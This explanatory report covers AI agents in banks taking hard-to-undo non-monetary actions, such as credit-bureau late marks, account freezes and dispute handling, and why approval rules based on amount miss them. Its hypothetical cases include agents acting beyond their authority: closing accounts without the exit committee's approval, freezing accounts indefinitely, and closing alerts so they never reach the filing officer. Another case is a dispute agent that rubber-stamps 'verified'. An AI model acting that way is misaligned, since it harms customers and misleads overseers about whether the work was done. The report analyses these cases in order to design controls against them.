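# Non-monetary bank actions by AI agents that are hard to undo

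## What these actions are and how banks approve work

A non-monetary bank action transfers no money, or only a trivial sum, but changes a customer's standing, access, privacy or legal position, or the bank's own legal position. Marking a loan payment late is an everyday example. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to match incoming payments to loan accounts. A borrower pays on time but mistypes the reference number, so the agent fails to find the payment and a month later marks the account thirty days past due. The bank then includes the late payment in its monthly report to the credit bureaus, the companies that compile people's borrowing records and sell them to lenders. When the borrower applies for a mortgage, the lender sees the late payment on a credit report and refuses the application.

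The case is hypothetical, but every step is routine. Once the borrower complains, the bank can find the payment and correct its own record in a minute. By then the mortgage lender has made its decision, and the house may have gone to another buyer. Human clerks make this mistake too, but an agent can make it on hundreds of accounts in an afternoon. The approval rules that might have stopped it usually depend on the size of a payment.

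### How an agent changes a bank record

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, some of which change records or send messages. The model only produces text, and a program called the harness turns some of that text into actions. The harness gives the model a list of tools, with the name, description and required inputs of each. These tools might look up an account, search for a payment or set a payment status. To use one, the model writes a structured request, such as "set payment status, account 4471, March, late". The harness checks that the agent may use that tool, attaches the agent's credentials and sends the request to the loan system. The loan system writes the new value and returns a confirmation, which the harness passes to the model as text so that it can continue. This exchange is called a tool call. A mistaken call has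 the same valid credentials and format as a correct one, so the loan system has no basis for rejecting it.

What an agent can do to a customer therefore depends heavily on its tools and credentials, as well as on the quality of the model. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) use the whole deployment as their unit of assessment: the model version, harness, tool list, credentials and environment. They point out that a product with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems. Hsu formerly led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US supervisor of national banks, as Acting Comptroller.

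The most important distinction for what follows is between drafting and executing. An agent that drafts produces something for a person to use, such as a memo, a proposed reply or a suggested account status, which has no effect on the customer until somebody acts on it. An agent that executes makes the tool call itself. Hsu and colleagues describe a loan-origination agent that pulls credit data, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to a bank system. Without that pause, the same agent would be an executing one. The OCC makes a similar distinction. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the regulator's newest document, relays the OCC's example that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal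 drafts.

In practice, an agent meant only to propose actions may also be executing them. If a nightly job sends out whatever is in the "proposed" column, the agent that fills the column is executing those actions. A reviewer who approves everything unread has much the same effect. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues would classify a deployment by its approval logs, and treat the agent as handling the whole task itself if the logs show reflexive acceptance, regardless of what the software settings require.

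### Approval matrices, maker-checker and the appeal of amount

Long before AI agents, banks had controls to keep one employee from committing them to something foolish or dishonest. An approval matrix is a table of who must approve which action, usually by amount and seniority. A simple one might let a branch officer approve loans of up to $50,000 alone, but require a regional manager's approval up to $1 million and a committee's above that. Maker-checker is a control that requires one party to prepare an action and another to approve it before it takes effect. In a wire-transfer system, the maker enters the payee and the amount, and the software holds the transfer in a queue until a second user, on a different login, approves it. The matrix determines who may act as checker and below what amount no checker is needed.

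Both carry over to agents fairly naturally. The agent becomes the maker, a person or a rule becomes the checker, and the queue becomes an approval gate, where software holds the agent's action until the checker allows it. The hard part is deciding which actions should need approval, because staff would spend all day on trivial approvals if every tool call had a gate.

Banks mostly use the dollar amount to decide how payments and loans must be approved, with good reason. Every payment and loan already has an amount, so software can compare it with a limit without anyone having to judge the case. Because a dollar is worth the same in the mortgage department as on the trading floor, head office can write one policy for both. The amount is also known before approval and roughly caps the direct loss: a bank that wrongly releases a $10,000 wire could lose about $10,000. Sorting by amount therefore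 lets senior staff spend their limited time on the approvals where the largest losses could occur.

None of this helps with the late-payment mark, because it has no amount to compare with a limit. Banks do put some non-monetary changes through maker-checker. A change to a payee's bank details is a common example, but the concern there is usually the payment that follows.

### Five families of action

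The late mark is an example of furnishing, in which a lender supplies account data to a credit bureau. The mark causes harm because other lenders, and sometimes landlords or employers, rely on the bureau's record and can't see the bank's own.

Account freezes and closures limit or end a customer's access to an account without taking any of the customer's money. A freeze temporarily blocks some or all use of the account, while a closure ends the account contract. Either can leave a customer unable to receive wages or pay rent. Critics call it debanking when banks close or refuse accounts for reasons that, in the critics' view, have little to do with the individual customer's risk.

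Banks must also report to the authorities. In the United States, the main report is the suspicious activity report (SAR), which is confidential and which a bank must file when it suspects crime. The customer isn't supposed to learn of it, and so can't contest it.

Disclosure of customer data covers sending a statement to the wrong address, answering a caller who pretends to be the customer, and giving records to somebody with no right to them. An agent that can read customer files and send email can disclose data without any special authority.

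The remaining family, binding notices, consists of messages and filings that change legal rights once someone sends, receives or records them. Examples include a letter demanding early repayment of a whole loan and a public filing that gives up the bank's claim on a borrower's collateral. The filing may harm the bank itself.

Hsu and colleagues sort agent actions largely by how hard they are to reverse. They rate a draft for a person as fully reversible, an external communication as hard to reverse, and a regulatory filing as irreversible with legal effect. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that an agent could disclose customer information or alter account records without any outage or system compromise, so banks' monitoring for cyberattacks may not flag it.

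### Restoration and compensation

"We can always reverse it" is a natural defence of letting an agent act alone. It can mean two quite different things. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore, set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. Someone has recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
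2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's intervention.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

All three conditions must hold at once. Banks keep many audit logs, but a log that records the old value doesn't ensure that the bank can restore it or that outsiders haven't already read the new one.

Before the monthly file goes to the credit bureau, a late mark set by an agent is easy to reverse. The account history still has the old value, the tool that wrote "late" can write "paid", and nobody outside the bank has seen the mark. After the file goes out, the copy that lenders see is in the bureau's database. The bank can send a correction but can't edit that copy itself, and any lender who has pulled the report has seen the mark. A scheduled job sends the file, so the mark becomes harder to undo even though the agent's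 tool call was the same. A bank that asks only whether a tool has an undo function will therefore get the wrong answer for part of every month.

The bank can then only compensate, which means taking a later action that offsets some of the harm without restoring the earlier state. It can correct the bureau's record, write to the mortgage lender and pay for the borrower's wasted application. Waghmare and Sufi call an action compensable only if a known further step reaches a state that the actor accepts as equivalent, at a cost that is bounded and knowable. A refund button or a delete command doesn't by itself establish that. A wrong $30 fee plainly meets the condition, but it's hard to see who could have stated in advance the maximum cost of a lost house purchase.

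Even on a bank's own systems, undoing an agent's action can take more than restoring a backup. In small recovery experiments by Waghmare and Sufi, some failures came from work done after the agent's action. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and then someone else edited it. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's change and kept the later one when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge left the file as it was.

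Their database trial is the closest match to a loan ledger. The agent's update had already taken permanent effect, so the database's rollback command could not cancel it. Because the old value had been saved, a reverse update could restore the record, even when someone had since changed a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the reverse update matched nothing and left the newer value in place, as it should. A bank that instead resets the whole account to an earlier copy can delete later changes, such as a new address.

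These tests used invented local data, with two variants per database scenario, and included no outside observers. They support the point about later changes well enough, but they can't show how often a bank could restore anything in practice. The five families most often fail the requirement that no outsider has seen the change, and there the argument rests on logic. That seems sufficient for obvious cases, such as a letter already read, but less so when a bureau has received a file that no lender has opened yet.

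### What banks run today, and under which rules

There are few public figures on bank agents, and most come from the banks themselves. According to Hsu and colleagues, BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform, Eliza, which supports more than 125 live AI uses. At DBS, a Singaporean bank, specialised agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, which is drafting in the sense above. JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo have comparable platforms in production. BNY's figures don't show how many of its agents can change a customer's record. Other banks may also have trouble giving such a number, because Hsu and colleagues report that many institutions struggle to state consistently which agents they have in production and what those agents may do.

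Supervisors expect banks' use of AI to move towards execution. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that banks may consider extending generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions". In October, Reuters reported in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) that the three main federal bank regulators were asking banks what limits they place on such systems, how they monitor and approve the systems' actions, and whether they can audit an agent's decisions afterwards.

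The written guidance is patchier. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, which covers how banks build, test and oversee quantitative models. The new guidance is known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2. In the OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave both out of scope. The guidance would have suited agents poorly anyway. The agencies define a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the vendor Roval AI, objects that agents produce actions. Checking whether an estimate is accurate doesn't show whether an action was authorised or reversible.

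Systems outside the guidance's scope still fall under a bank's own wider risk management, according to a footnote to SR 26-2 that Roval AI quotes. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that the agencies can still act against unsafe practices that stem from poorly managed model risk.

The agencies also promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents, "in the near future". Such a request gathers comments and imposes no rules. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described the request as still planned in June 2026, and the agencies don't appear to have issued it since. The FDIC has published a separate request that mentions agentic AI, but that request concerns the agency's technology examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination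 program as AI threats grow*.

The OCC meanwhile filled part of the gap alone on 4 November 2026, when it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that covers agents and takes its title from the federal government's new term for AI. The framework creates no new requirements. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists factors that examiners may weigh, including the consequence and reversibility of an action, its potential impact on customers, and the system's autonomy and permissions. The OCC outlines four risk tiers but assigns no fixed controls to any of them, so each bank still has to work out which of its agents' actions it could undo.

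## Why approval rules based on amount miss them

### A late mark goes through the matrix

A bank's approval matrix might let an agent act alone below £1,000, require a team leader's approval from £1,000 to £25,000, and require a manager's approval above that. Code in the bank's approval gate compares every tool call with these limits. When the agent requests a refund of £1,400, the code finds 1,400 in the amount field and puts the refund in the team leader's queue. But when the agent asks to set the March payment on account 4471 to "late", the request contains only an account, a month and a status, so there is no amount to compare with the limits.

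The result depends on how a programmer handled the empty field. A common shortcut is to treat a missing number as zero. Zero is less than £1,000, so the rule allows the action, the loan system records "late", and the log shows an action within the agent's authority. Every action that isn't a payment then falls into the lowest tier, which the bank created for small payments.

Commercial tools for controlling agents include rules of this kind. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives an example policy that lets one named user issue refunds under $500. Elsewhere in its documentation, AWS lists "Amount-Based Restrictions" as a common pattern, with a $10,000 limit on transfers. By default, the product sensibly refuses any call that no policy covers, so a tool for changing payment statuses wouldn't work until an engineer wrote a policy to permit it. But the engineer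 would have no amount to put in the condition, and the easiest policy to write has no condition.

In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policyを試してみた*, a Japanese developer's tutorial for the same product, the ordering tool's code treats a missing amount as zero, but the policy checked before the tool runs permits an order only if it has an amount. Like that policy, Waghmare and Sufi's software for classifying agent actions is strict by default and puts any call it doesn't recognise in the most restrictive class.

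The bank could apply its approval matrix to another amount on the account, such as the arrears or the outstanding balance. The arrears on a single missed payment are usually small, so the late mark would stay in the lowest tier. If the bank used the outstanding balance, every routine status change on a mortgage would need a manager's approval, while a wrong mark on a small loan would not. Other lenders can hold a wrong mark against the borrower whatever the size of the loan.

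### Where the harm goes instead

The amount a lender records as owed can be a poor guide to the harm done, as a dispute over a laptop shows. In December 1998 a Mr Durkin bought a £1,499 computer from PC World in Aberdeen, paying a £50 deposit and borrowing the rest from HFC Bank. He took it back the next morning because it lacked the internal modem he had asked for. The shop wouldn't accept the return, so he refused to pay the loan. In July 1999 HFC put his arrears at £326.22, and it then reported him to the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax as being in default. The entries stayed on file until about 2005 or 2006, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Durkin v DSG Retail Limited and another* (2014).

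HFC could lose at most the £1,449 it had lent. But its report harmed Durkin, who couldn't open accounts with card companies and other lenders, and HFC's books didn't measure that harm.

The harm also came late. Durkin claimed that the bad record had kept him from buying a house in Spain in October 2003, four years after HFC's report to the bureaus. Even a bank that watched closely for trouble in the weeks after a change would have seen little. By 2003 the harm had spread well beyond HFC, because lenders that had never dealt with HFC were relying on its report, and HFC could not have listed those lenders in advance.

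One fault can also cause many errors. In 2008 another lender, Creation Consumer Finance, settled a dispute with a customer, Mark Halliday, by agreeing to cancel his credit agreement, pay him £1,500 and delete his data. But Equifax's record showed him owing £1,500 in every month from February to September. In *Halliday v Creation Consumer Finance Ltd (CCF)* (2013), the Court of Appeal treated this as a single episode because all the entries came from one technical error. That error was on one customer's file, but an agent with a faulty rule for matching payments would apply it to every account it handled, just as a faulty fraud rule could freeze accounts in bulk. Banks can guard against a run of small payments by capping the day's total, but that cap would not catch a thousand late-payment marks, because they move no money.

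Halliday's case also shows why bank staff may not notice false entries. Creation mistakenly sent the £1,500 to a closed bank account, paid him again, and then went to court to recover the first payment, but it was Halliday who found the false entries. People check payments because the bank's totals must agree with the payment network's, and a payee who receives nothing will complain. A payment status has no matching entry anywhere else. When an agent fails to match a borrower's payment, the money sits in a holding account until someone asks whose it is. That person can then apply it to the right loan, and the books will balance with the late mark still in place.

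### An illustrative rule

If amount is a poor guide, the bank needs some other way to decide which actions deserve a reviewer's time. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented inputs, but it does contain the quantities that matter. Review an action before it takes effect if

p × d × [(1 − f) × H + R] > c

where

- p is the chance that the action is wrong
- d is the share of errors that a reviewer catches
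- H is the harm that a wrong action causes
- f is the share of that harm that the bank can repair
- R is the cost of the repair
- c is the cost of the review.

A review helps only when the action is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p × d. The term in brackets is the total loss the bank and everyone else then avoid, which is the harm that would have remained after repair plus the cost of repairing the rest.

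The share f refers to the harm, not the record, because an action that can be compensated may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives, as Waghmare and Sufi point out. The speed of compensation therefore matters. In an interview in *Agentic AI in Banking* (Vorster, 2026), Rachael Hadaway of FICO, a credit-scoring and software company, says a bank can correct a wrongly declined payment in minutes, but a wrongly closed account takes weeks to unwind.

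Suppose that p is 0.5%, d is 70% and a review costs £4. An agent proposes a £200 refund. If it is a mistake, the bank can recover 90% of the money at a cost of £10:

0.005 × 0.7 × (0.1 × £200 + £10) ≈ £0.11

Nobody should spend £4 to save 11p, so the refund goes ahead. The same agent then proposes a late mark that will go to the credit bureaus. A wrong mark would cause £3,000 of harm, of which the bank could repair 30%, at a cost of £150:

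0.005 × 0.7 × (0.7 × £3,000 + £150) ≈ £7.88

This time the review is worth almost twice its cost. A £1,000 limit lets both actions through without review, and ranking them by amount would put the £200 action first, even though the action that moves no money is more worth reviewing.

The result depends on counting harm to the customer. A bank that counted only its own £150 repair bill would value the review at about £0.53 and skip it. That approach is hard to justify under UK regulation. Deloitte's *AI Operating Models in Banking* notes that firms must avoid foreseeable harm to customers, not just put it right afterwards.

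A more basic objection is that nobody can say what a wrong credit record costs in pounds. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, use a similar formula, in which expected harm is the chance of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and its reach. They argue that there is no defensible way to put a dollar value on an exposed customer record, and that choosing one hides a value judgement inside a constant. They are right, and the £3,000 is such a judgement. But to apply the rule, a bank only has to decide whether the harm is above or below the point where the answer changes.

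### When the answer changes

For the bureau entry, the answer changes at these values, with the other inputs held fixed:

| Input | Value used | Review stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, p | 0.5% | below about 0.25% |
| Share of errors caught, d | 70% | below about 36% |
| Harm, H | £3,000 | below about £1,418 |
| Share repairable, f | 30% | above about 67% |
| Cost of review, c | £4 | above about £7.88 |

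The cost of repair hardly matters, since the review would still be worth £7.35 if repairs were free. The refund is much further from the break-even point. Reviewing it would be worthwhile only if the agent got about 19% of refunds wrong, or if the refund were about £11,300. The £11,300 threshold is an ordinary amount limit of the kind used in the approval matrix, which is reassuring because the harm from a wrong refund does grow with the sum.

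Two court awards fall on either side of the £1,418 threshold. Halliday received £1 in nominal damages and £750 for distress, after failing to show that the entries had damaged his credit. With H at £751, the review is worth about £2.36 and the bank should skip it. Durkin received £8,000 for injury to his credit, a sum HFC hadn't contested. At that amount, the review is worth about £20. The trial judge had also awarded him £6,880 for extra interest and £101,794 for the lost gain on the Spanish house. An appeal court removed both awards for lack of evidence, and the UK Supreme Court had no power to revisit those facts. If both had stood, the review would have been worth about £286.

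Awards like these are a weak basis for estimating H. They measure only the harm a customer managed to prove, and customers who never discover the entry don't sue. Both cases also predate AI agents. Still, they suggest that the same kind of mistake can harm one customer more than ten times as much as another, and a bank can't easily tell in advance which customer is about to apply for a mortgage.

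Of the inputs, d is the most likely to be lower than assumed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the dilemma of approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" by reflex if there are too many prompts, but the agent can do irreversible damage if there are too few. So d falls as a bank adds reviews, and below about 36% even the bureau entry is no longer worth reviewing. Hadaway suggests tracking how often each reviewer overrides the agent, since a very low rate may mean that nobody is reading. This is sensible, but a low rate is weak evidence when errors are rare. With the figures above, a diligent reviewer would have about a one-in-six chance of overriding nothing in 500 approvals.

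### When one fault causes all the errors

The arithmetic so far assumes that errors are independent. An agent that made 1,000 bureau entries a day would then get about five wrong each day, and hardly ever more than a dozen. Suppose instead that the errors share a cause. On one day in 200, the payment file arrives in a new format and the agent marks every account late. The average is still five errors a day and p is still 0.5%, but the bank wrongly reports 1,000 customers on that one day and none on the other 199.

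Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding more agents built on the same underlying model doesn't average out the errors they share, whereas adding unrelated agents would average out theirs. They write about the whole financial system and chose their numbers to illustrate the mathematics, but the point also applies inside a single bank.

Reviewing a refund is worth far more when the whole batch could share a fault. If errors are independent, a £4 check on one refund out of 1,000 saves an expected 11p. If a fault would affect the whole batch, a reviewer who spots it in one refund can stop all of them. The same check then saves about £105 on average, which makes even a small refund worth checking. This works only if the bank holds the batch until someone has checked a sample. Reviewing every refund would mostly waste money, because a few checks would catch nearly all such faults.

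That conclusion fails if the fault misleads the reviewer too. Suppose the new file format also leaves the payment history blank on reviewers' screens. Everyone on the team looks for the payment, doesn't find it and approves the late mark, so checking all 1,000 entries is no better than checking one. Nagaraj and Lee warn of "wrong-way" risk, a credit term for factors that get worse together. Here, d falls as p rises. The repairable share may also fall, because correcting 1,000 entries takes longer than correcting five, and lenders keep reading the wrong ones in the meantime.

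### The value of waiting

A bank can also catch mistakes by delaying an action, even if nobody reviews it. The reasoning comes from economists' work on irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land, by Arrow and Fisher in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separately by Claude Henry in the same year. An owner who waits can still build after learning more about the land's value as wilderness, but that information is no use to an owner who has already built. Waiting therefore has a value beyond the immediate costs and benefits, even for someone who isn't risk-averse. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and some prospect of learning more.

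A late mark that is about to leave the bank meets all three conditions. Suppose holding each new mark back from one monthly file would expose 40% of the wrong ones, because staff would trace unmatched payments and borrowers would answer a reminder. With the earlier figures, the delay saves 0.005 × 0.4 × £2,250, or £4.50 per mark, and needs no reviewer. The bank should wait if a month's delay costs less than that per mark.

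Holding back an entry is useful only if the lender learns something while it waits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explains that Arrow and Fisher had in mind information that comes with time, whatever the decision. But banks often learn about wrong entries when a customer sees the damage and complains. Halliday discovered his entries in May 2008, after they had been on file for months. If the lender had held them back without telling him, he would have had nothing to discover, and the lender would have learned little by waiting.

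Writing to the customer first makes the delay more useful. HFC wrote to Durkin before reporting him, and he telephoned to say he had cancelled the purchase and owed nothing. HFC then reported him without making any enquiries. The Supreme Court thought it should have waited until the dispute was resolved.

Delay also harms others. If Durkin had been an ordinary defaulter, other lenders would have kept giving him credit without knowing about the debt. A court didn't settle his dispute with the shop until March 2008, so waiting for its decision would have meant saying nothing for a very long time.

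With suspected fraud, waiting can cost more than acting on a false alarm. Suppose an agent sees a 30% chance that a thief controls an account holding £5,000, and suppose freezing a genuine customer's account for an afternoon does £200 of harm. If a thief would take all the money during the wait, then on average waiting costs £1,500 and freezing costs £140. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning still applies, but it now favours freezing the account over closing it, because closing a frozen account later is easier than reopening a closed one.

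### The authorities banks already have

Bankers can reasonably object that no competent bank relies on amounts alone. A signatory list names the people who can sign documents on the bank's behalf. An exit committee decides which customers the bank will drop, and a named filing officer decides which suspicions to report to the authorities. These non-financial authorities predate language models and depend on the type of decision, not the amount involved. On this view, a bank that lets an agent close accounts because closure costs £0 is failing to apply rules it already has.

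The reply is largely right for closures, SARs and formal notices, but much weaker for bureau entries and disclosures, because a committee is unlikely to meet to set one payment status or approve one emailed statement. Clerks have always done this work in volume, and part of the protection was that they did it slowly, with colleagues nearby who might notice something odd. Deloitte, which sells advice on such projects, calls this kind of friction "load-bearing". In its hypothetical example, a bank replaces a manual process with an agent. The old process included a compliance review that regularly caught bad data from an outside supplier. Nobody builds an equivalent into the new one, so the bad data goes through until a later review finds it.

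Even a formal authority protects customers only if it can stop the agent's tool call. Suppose the exit committee records its decisions in minutes, and the agent has an account-maintenance tool that can set an account to "closed". The account system checks the agent's credentials but not the minutes. A clerk with the same access would probably know to wait for the committee. Even if the agent has been instructed to wait, it could misread or lose track of the instruction, and the call would still go through.

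Hsu and colleagues propose tests that expose this gap. A bank's claim about what an agent may do fails if the agent's access rights permit anything else, and a claim about its controls fails if a control exists on paper but not in the running system. The bank can easily test the exit committee this way by using the agent's own credentials, in a copy of its systems, to try to close an account whose closure the committee hasn't approved. If the account closes, the committee has no control over the agent.

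Other bypasses are easier to miss because the agent never performs the protected act itself. An agent that can't close an account may be able to freeze it indefinitely, which has much the same effect on the customer. A signatory list may cover paper letters while the agent sends its demands by email. The filing officer can also be bypassed if alerts never reach them. Hsu and colleagues describe a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts by itself. If a bank used such an agent to screen for suspicious activity, the agent would decide what not to report, and the officer would see only the alerts it hadn't closed.

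The bankers' reply is right where the software enforces the authority. An account system could block any closure that lacks a decision number from the exit committee, whoever requests it. The bank could also withhold the closure tool from agents altogether. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, advises organisations to limit agents' access to tools at the planning stage. On a shared platform where employees build their own agents, the bank also has to check the template that issues credentials. According to Hsu and colleagues, a template that grants too much access would put the same fault in every agent at once, and an assessment of any single agent would not show it.

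## Sending data to credit bureaus

Suppose a customer loses some of her working hours and can't afford the $620 monthly payment on her car loan. Her bank agrees to a hardship plan under which she will pay $250 a month for six months and the bank will keep reporting the account as current. She pays the $250 on time, but the letter describing the plan is in the collections department's files, and the AI agent that prepares account statuses reads only the loan system. It finds a payment of $250 instead of $620 and, once the shortfall is a month old, codes the account 30 days late.

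### From the loan system to a mortgage quote

Once a month, the bank's software copies the status of every loan into a file for the credit bureaus. US lenders use a standard layout called Metro 2, which gives each account a record with fixed fields for the balance, the amount past due, dates and a two-digit status code. Code 11 means current and code 71 means 30 to 59 days late, so the agent's mistake enters the file as a single wrong digit. Each record also includes the previous 24 months of payment history, so next month's file will repeat the mistake.

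Software can check the file before it is sent, but it can only catch entries that make no sense. According to a *Consent Order* (2025) from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), American Honda Finance, the carmaker's lending arm, reported nearly 4,000 accounts with a balance smaller than the amount past due. A simple rule would catch that error. The hardship customer's record would pass, because $370 past due is consistent with a status of 71.

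The file goes to Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and each adds the record to its own file on the customer. Scoring companies then use models to turn such files into credit scores. *Credit Scores* (2024) explains that these scores rank borrowers by how likely they are to default. Other lenders use the score to decide whether to lend and at what rate. In this example, the customer has applied for a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage. The late mark on her reports raises the lender's quote from 6.5% to 7%, which adds about $100 to each monthly payment.

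### A dispute, and an agent that answers "verified"

The customer learns of the mark from the mortgage lender. She disputes it with one of the bureaus and attaches the letter about her plan. The bureau converts her complaint into a form, with a code for the type of dispute, and sends it to the bank through e-OSCAR, a system that the bureaus share with lenders. The bank can change the data, delete it or reply that it has verified the data as correct, in which case the bureau will usually leave the mark in place.

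Suppose a second agent handles these disputes. It compares the bureau's entry with the loan system, finds "30 days late" in both and answers "verified". The two match because the bureau's entry was copied from the loan system. To find the mistake, the agent would have to open the letter and check her payments against the plan.

People have made this mistake too. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against TD Bank found that staff handling disputes did not always review all the relevant information the bureaus had sent. The larger failure was that TD left more than 22,000 bureau disputes uninvestigated. After moving staff to another regulatory matter, it also went seven months without investigating disputes that customers of its store-branded cards sent directly to the bank.

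An agent could help by working through such a backlog in days. But if it checks badly, it may leave some customers worse off than if the bank had never answered. A bureau must delete a disputed entry that the lender doesn't verify in time, and TD came to rely on this. It was a poor remedy because TD never confirmed the deletions with the bureaus, asked customers whether they wanted them, or changed its own records, but some wrong entries would still have disappeared. An agent that answers "verified" to every dispute within a minute would keep all of those wrong entries on file, while the bank's figures would show that it met every deadline.

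A company can also change disputed data but tell the customer that it verified the data, as Honda did with some customers.

### What a correction restores

Suppose a staff member reads the letter three weeks later and sends a correction. By then the customer has signed the mortgage at 7% because the seller wouldn't wait.

| What the late mark changed | After the correction |
|---|---|
| The bureaus' records | Correct, if the bank informs every bureau that received the mark |
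| The bank's own payment history | Correct only if someone changes it too. Otherwise the next monthly file sends the mark again |
| Her credit score | New scores no longer count the mark |
| Credit reports that lenders have already bought | Unchanged in those lenders' files |
| A card limit that another bank has cut | Unchanged unless that bank decides to raise it |
| Her mortgage rate | 7% until she refinances, at her own expense |

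The bank can send the correction before the next monthly file. FTI Consulting's *The High Cost of Furnishing Inaccurate Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (2022) lists the Automated Universal Dataform among the ways to furnish data, and lenders use that form to correct single accounts between files. A mortgage lender can also pay for a "rapid rescore", in which the bureaus update a borrower's file within days if she has proof of the error. With either, the customer might have kept the lower rate if she had known about the mark before she signed. Over five years, the higher rate costs her close to $6,000 extra.

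Sometimes a lender can't repair the record. Honda failed to report when about 170,000 delinquent accounts first fell behind, and it eventually concluded that it couldn't supply the missing dates. The harm was probably small, because Honda had reported nothing else negative about nearly all of those accounts. But a bank that lets an agent overwrite a date without keeping the old one could also find itself unable to correct the record.

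### What US law requires of the lender

The U.S. Fair Credit Reporting Act forbids lenders to furnish data that they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. Reasonable cause means specific knowledge, beyond a customer's allegation alone, that would give a reasonable person substantial doubts about the data's accuracy. If a lender clearly gives customers an address for reporting errors, this rule doesn't apply, and the lender breaks the Act's accuracy requirement only if it furnishes data that is in fact wrong after a customer has written to that address to point out the error.

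This works badly for an error the customer doesn't know about. The Act requires lenders to tell customers in writing about negative reporting no later than 30 days after it happens. But the notice can be a general line on an earlier billing statement, and one notice covers all later entries on the same account, so the hardship customer may have received hers months before the agent made its mistake.

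Once a lender determines that data it has sent to the bureaus is wrong or incomplete, it must promptly send a correction and stop sending the wrong version. Regulation V, which implements the Act, also requires lenders to have reasonable written policies on the accuracy and integrity of the data they furnish. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), integrity includes furnishing data in a form that makes it less likely to appear incorrectly on a credit report. It also includes furnishing any item listed in the rules that the lender has and whose absence would probably mislead. A bank will have trouble showing that its policies are reasonable if it gives its agent access to the loan system but not the hardship records.

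The CFPB's *§ 1022.43 Direct disputes* requires a lender to reasonably investigate an entry that a customer disputes with it directly, and to review everything relevant that she sent. The lender normally has 30 days, or 45 if she sends more information during that time. It can refuse to investigate a frivolous dispute, including one that lacks the necessary details, but must tell her why within five business days of deciding. An agent could easily overuse this exception. Honda wrongly dismissed at least seven disputes as frivolous or irrelevant, and ignored others because customers hadn't proved their identity in two different ways, which the rules don't require.

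The same deadline applies to disputes that arrive through a bureau. If the lender finds an error, it must report the result to all the nationwide bureaus that received the data. It must also change, delete or block any entry it can't verify, so it should never answer "verified" when the evidence is missing.

If the bank mishandles a dispute, the customer's right to sue under the Act depends on whether she went through a bureau or directly to the bank. Only regulators and state officials can enforce a lender's duties to furnish accurate data, correct it and investigate direct disputes. Customers can sue only over the duties that begin when a bureau passes on a dispute. The law firm Consumer Attorneys' *The Statutory Architecture of Furnisher Duties Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681s-2(b)* attributes this to a decision by Congress that lenders shouldn't face lawsuits just for reporting information that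 later proves wrong. So if the hardship customer only phones her bank, and the bank promises to fix the mark and then forgets, she has no claim under the Act. If she goes through a bureau and the bank's agent answers "verified" without looking at the letter, she may have one. The dispute agent's mistake therefore exposes the bank to a greater risk of a lawsuit than the original late mark does, even though the mark began the harm.

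Late payments can stay on a US credit report for seven years, and most bankruptcies for ten. When a lender writes off a debt as a loss, the seven years depend on when the borrower first fell behind. For at least 47,000 accounts, TD instead reported the write-off date, which was several months later. The debts looked more recent than they were and could have stayed on file too long. An AI agent that enters the wrong date could cause the same problem, even if it reports the account's status correctly.

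### Two lenders and what happened to their orders

The TD and Honda cases show how long such errors can last in a system that nobody checks. From 2015, a debt collector sent TD a monthly file of the payments it had received, but TD failed to enter them in its own records. The bank then misreported more than 28,000 accounts, including accounts that customers had paid or settled in full. An outside firm prepared the data for the bureaus, and TD had no controls of its own to check it. TD discovered the problem in April 2017 but did not send the bureaus a first correction until June 2019. This is the same kind of error as the unmatched payment at the start of this report, although no AI was involved.

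Honda's case is the closest precedent for the hardship plan. Between February 2020 and May 2021, Honda agreed to let customers defer payments on nearly 85,000 accounts and promised to report those accounts as current, but reported them as delinquent. TD made similar errors on hundreds of accounts. Both lenders broke a pandemic rule that required them to report such customers as current, which covered anyone who was up to date when their plan began.

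That rule covered only the pandemic and expired in August 2023. Today, whether it is wrong to report a customer on a hardship plan as late depends mostly on what the lender agreed to. If the hardship customer's letter had offered lower payments but hadn't mentioned credit reporting, the bank might have been entitled to report her as late against the original terms. An agent therefore has to apply the terms of each customer's agreement rather than rely on a "hardship plan" flag.

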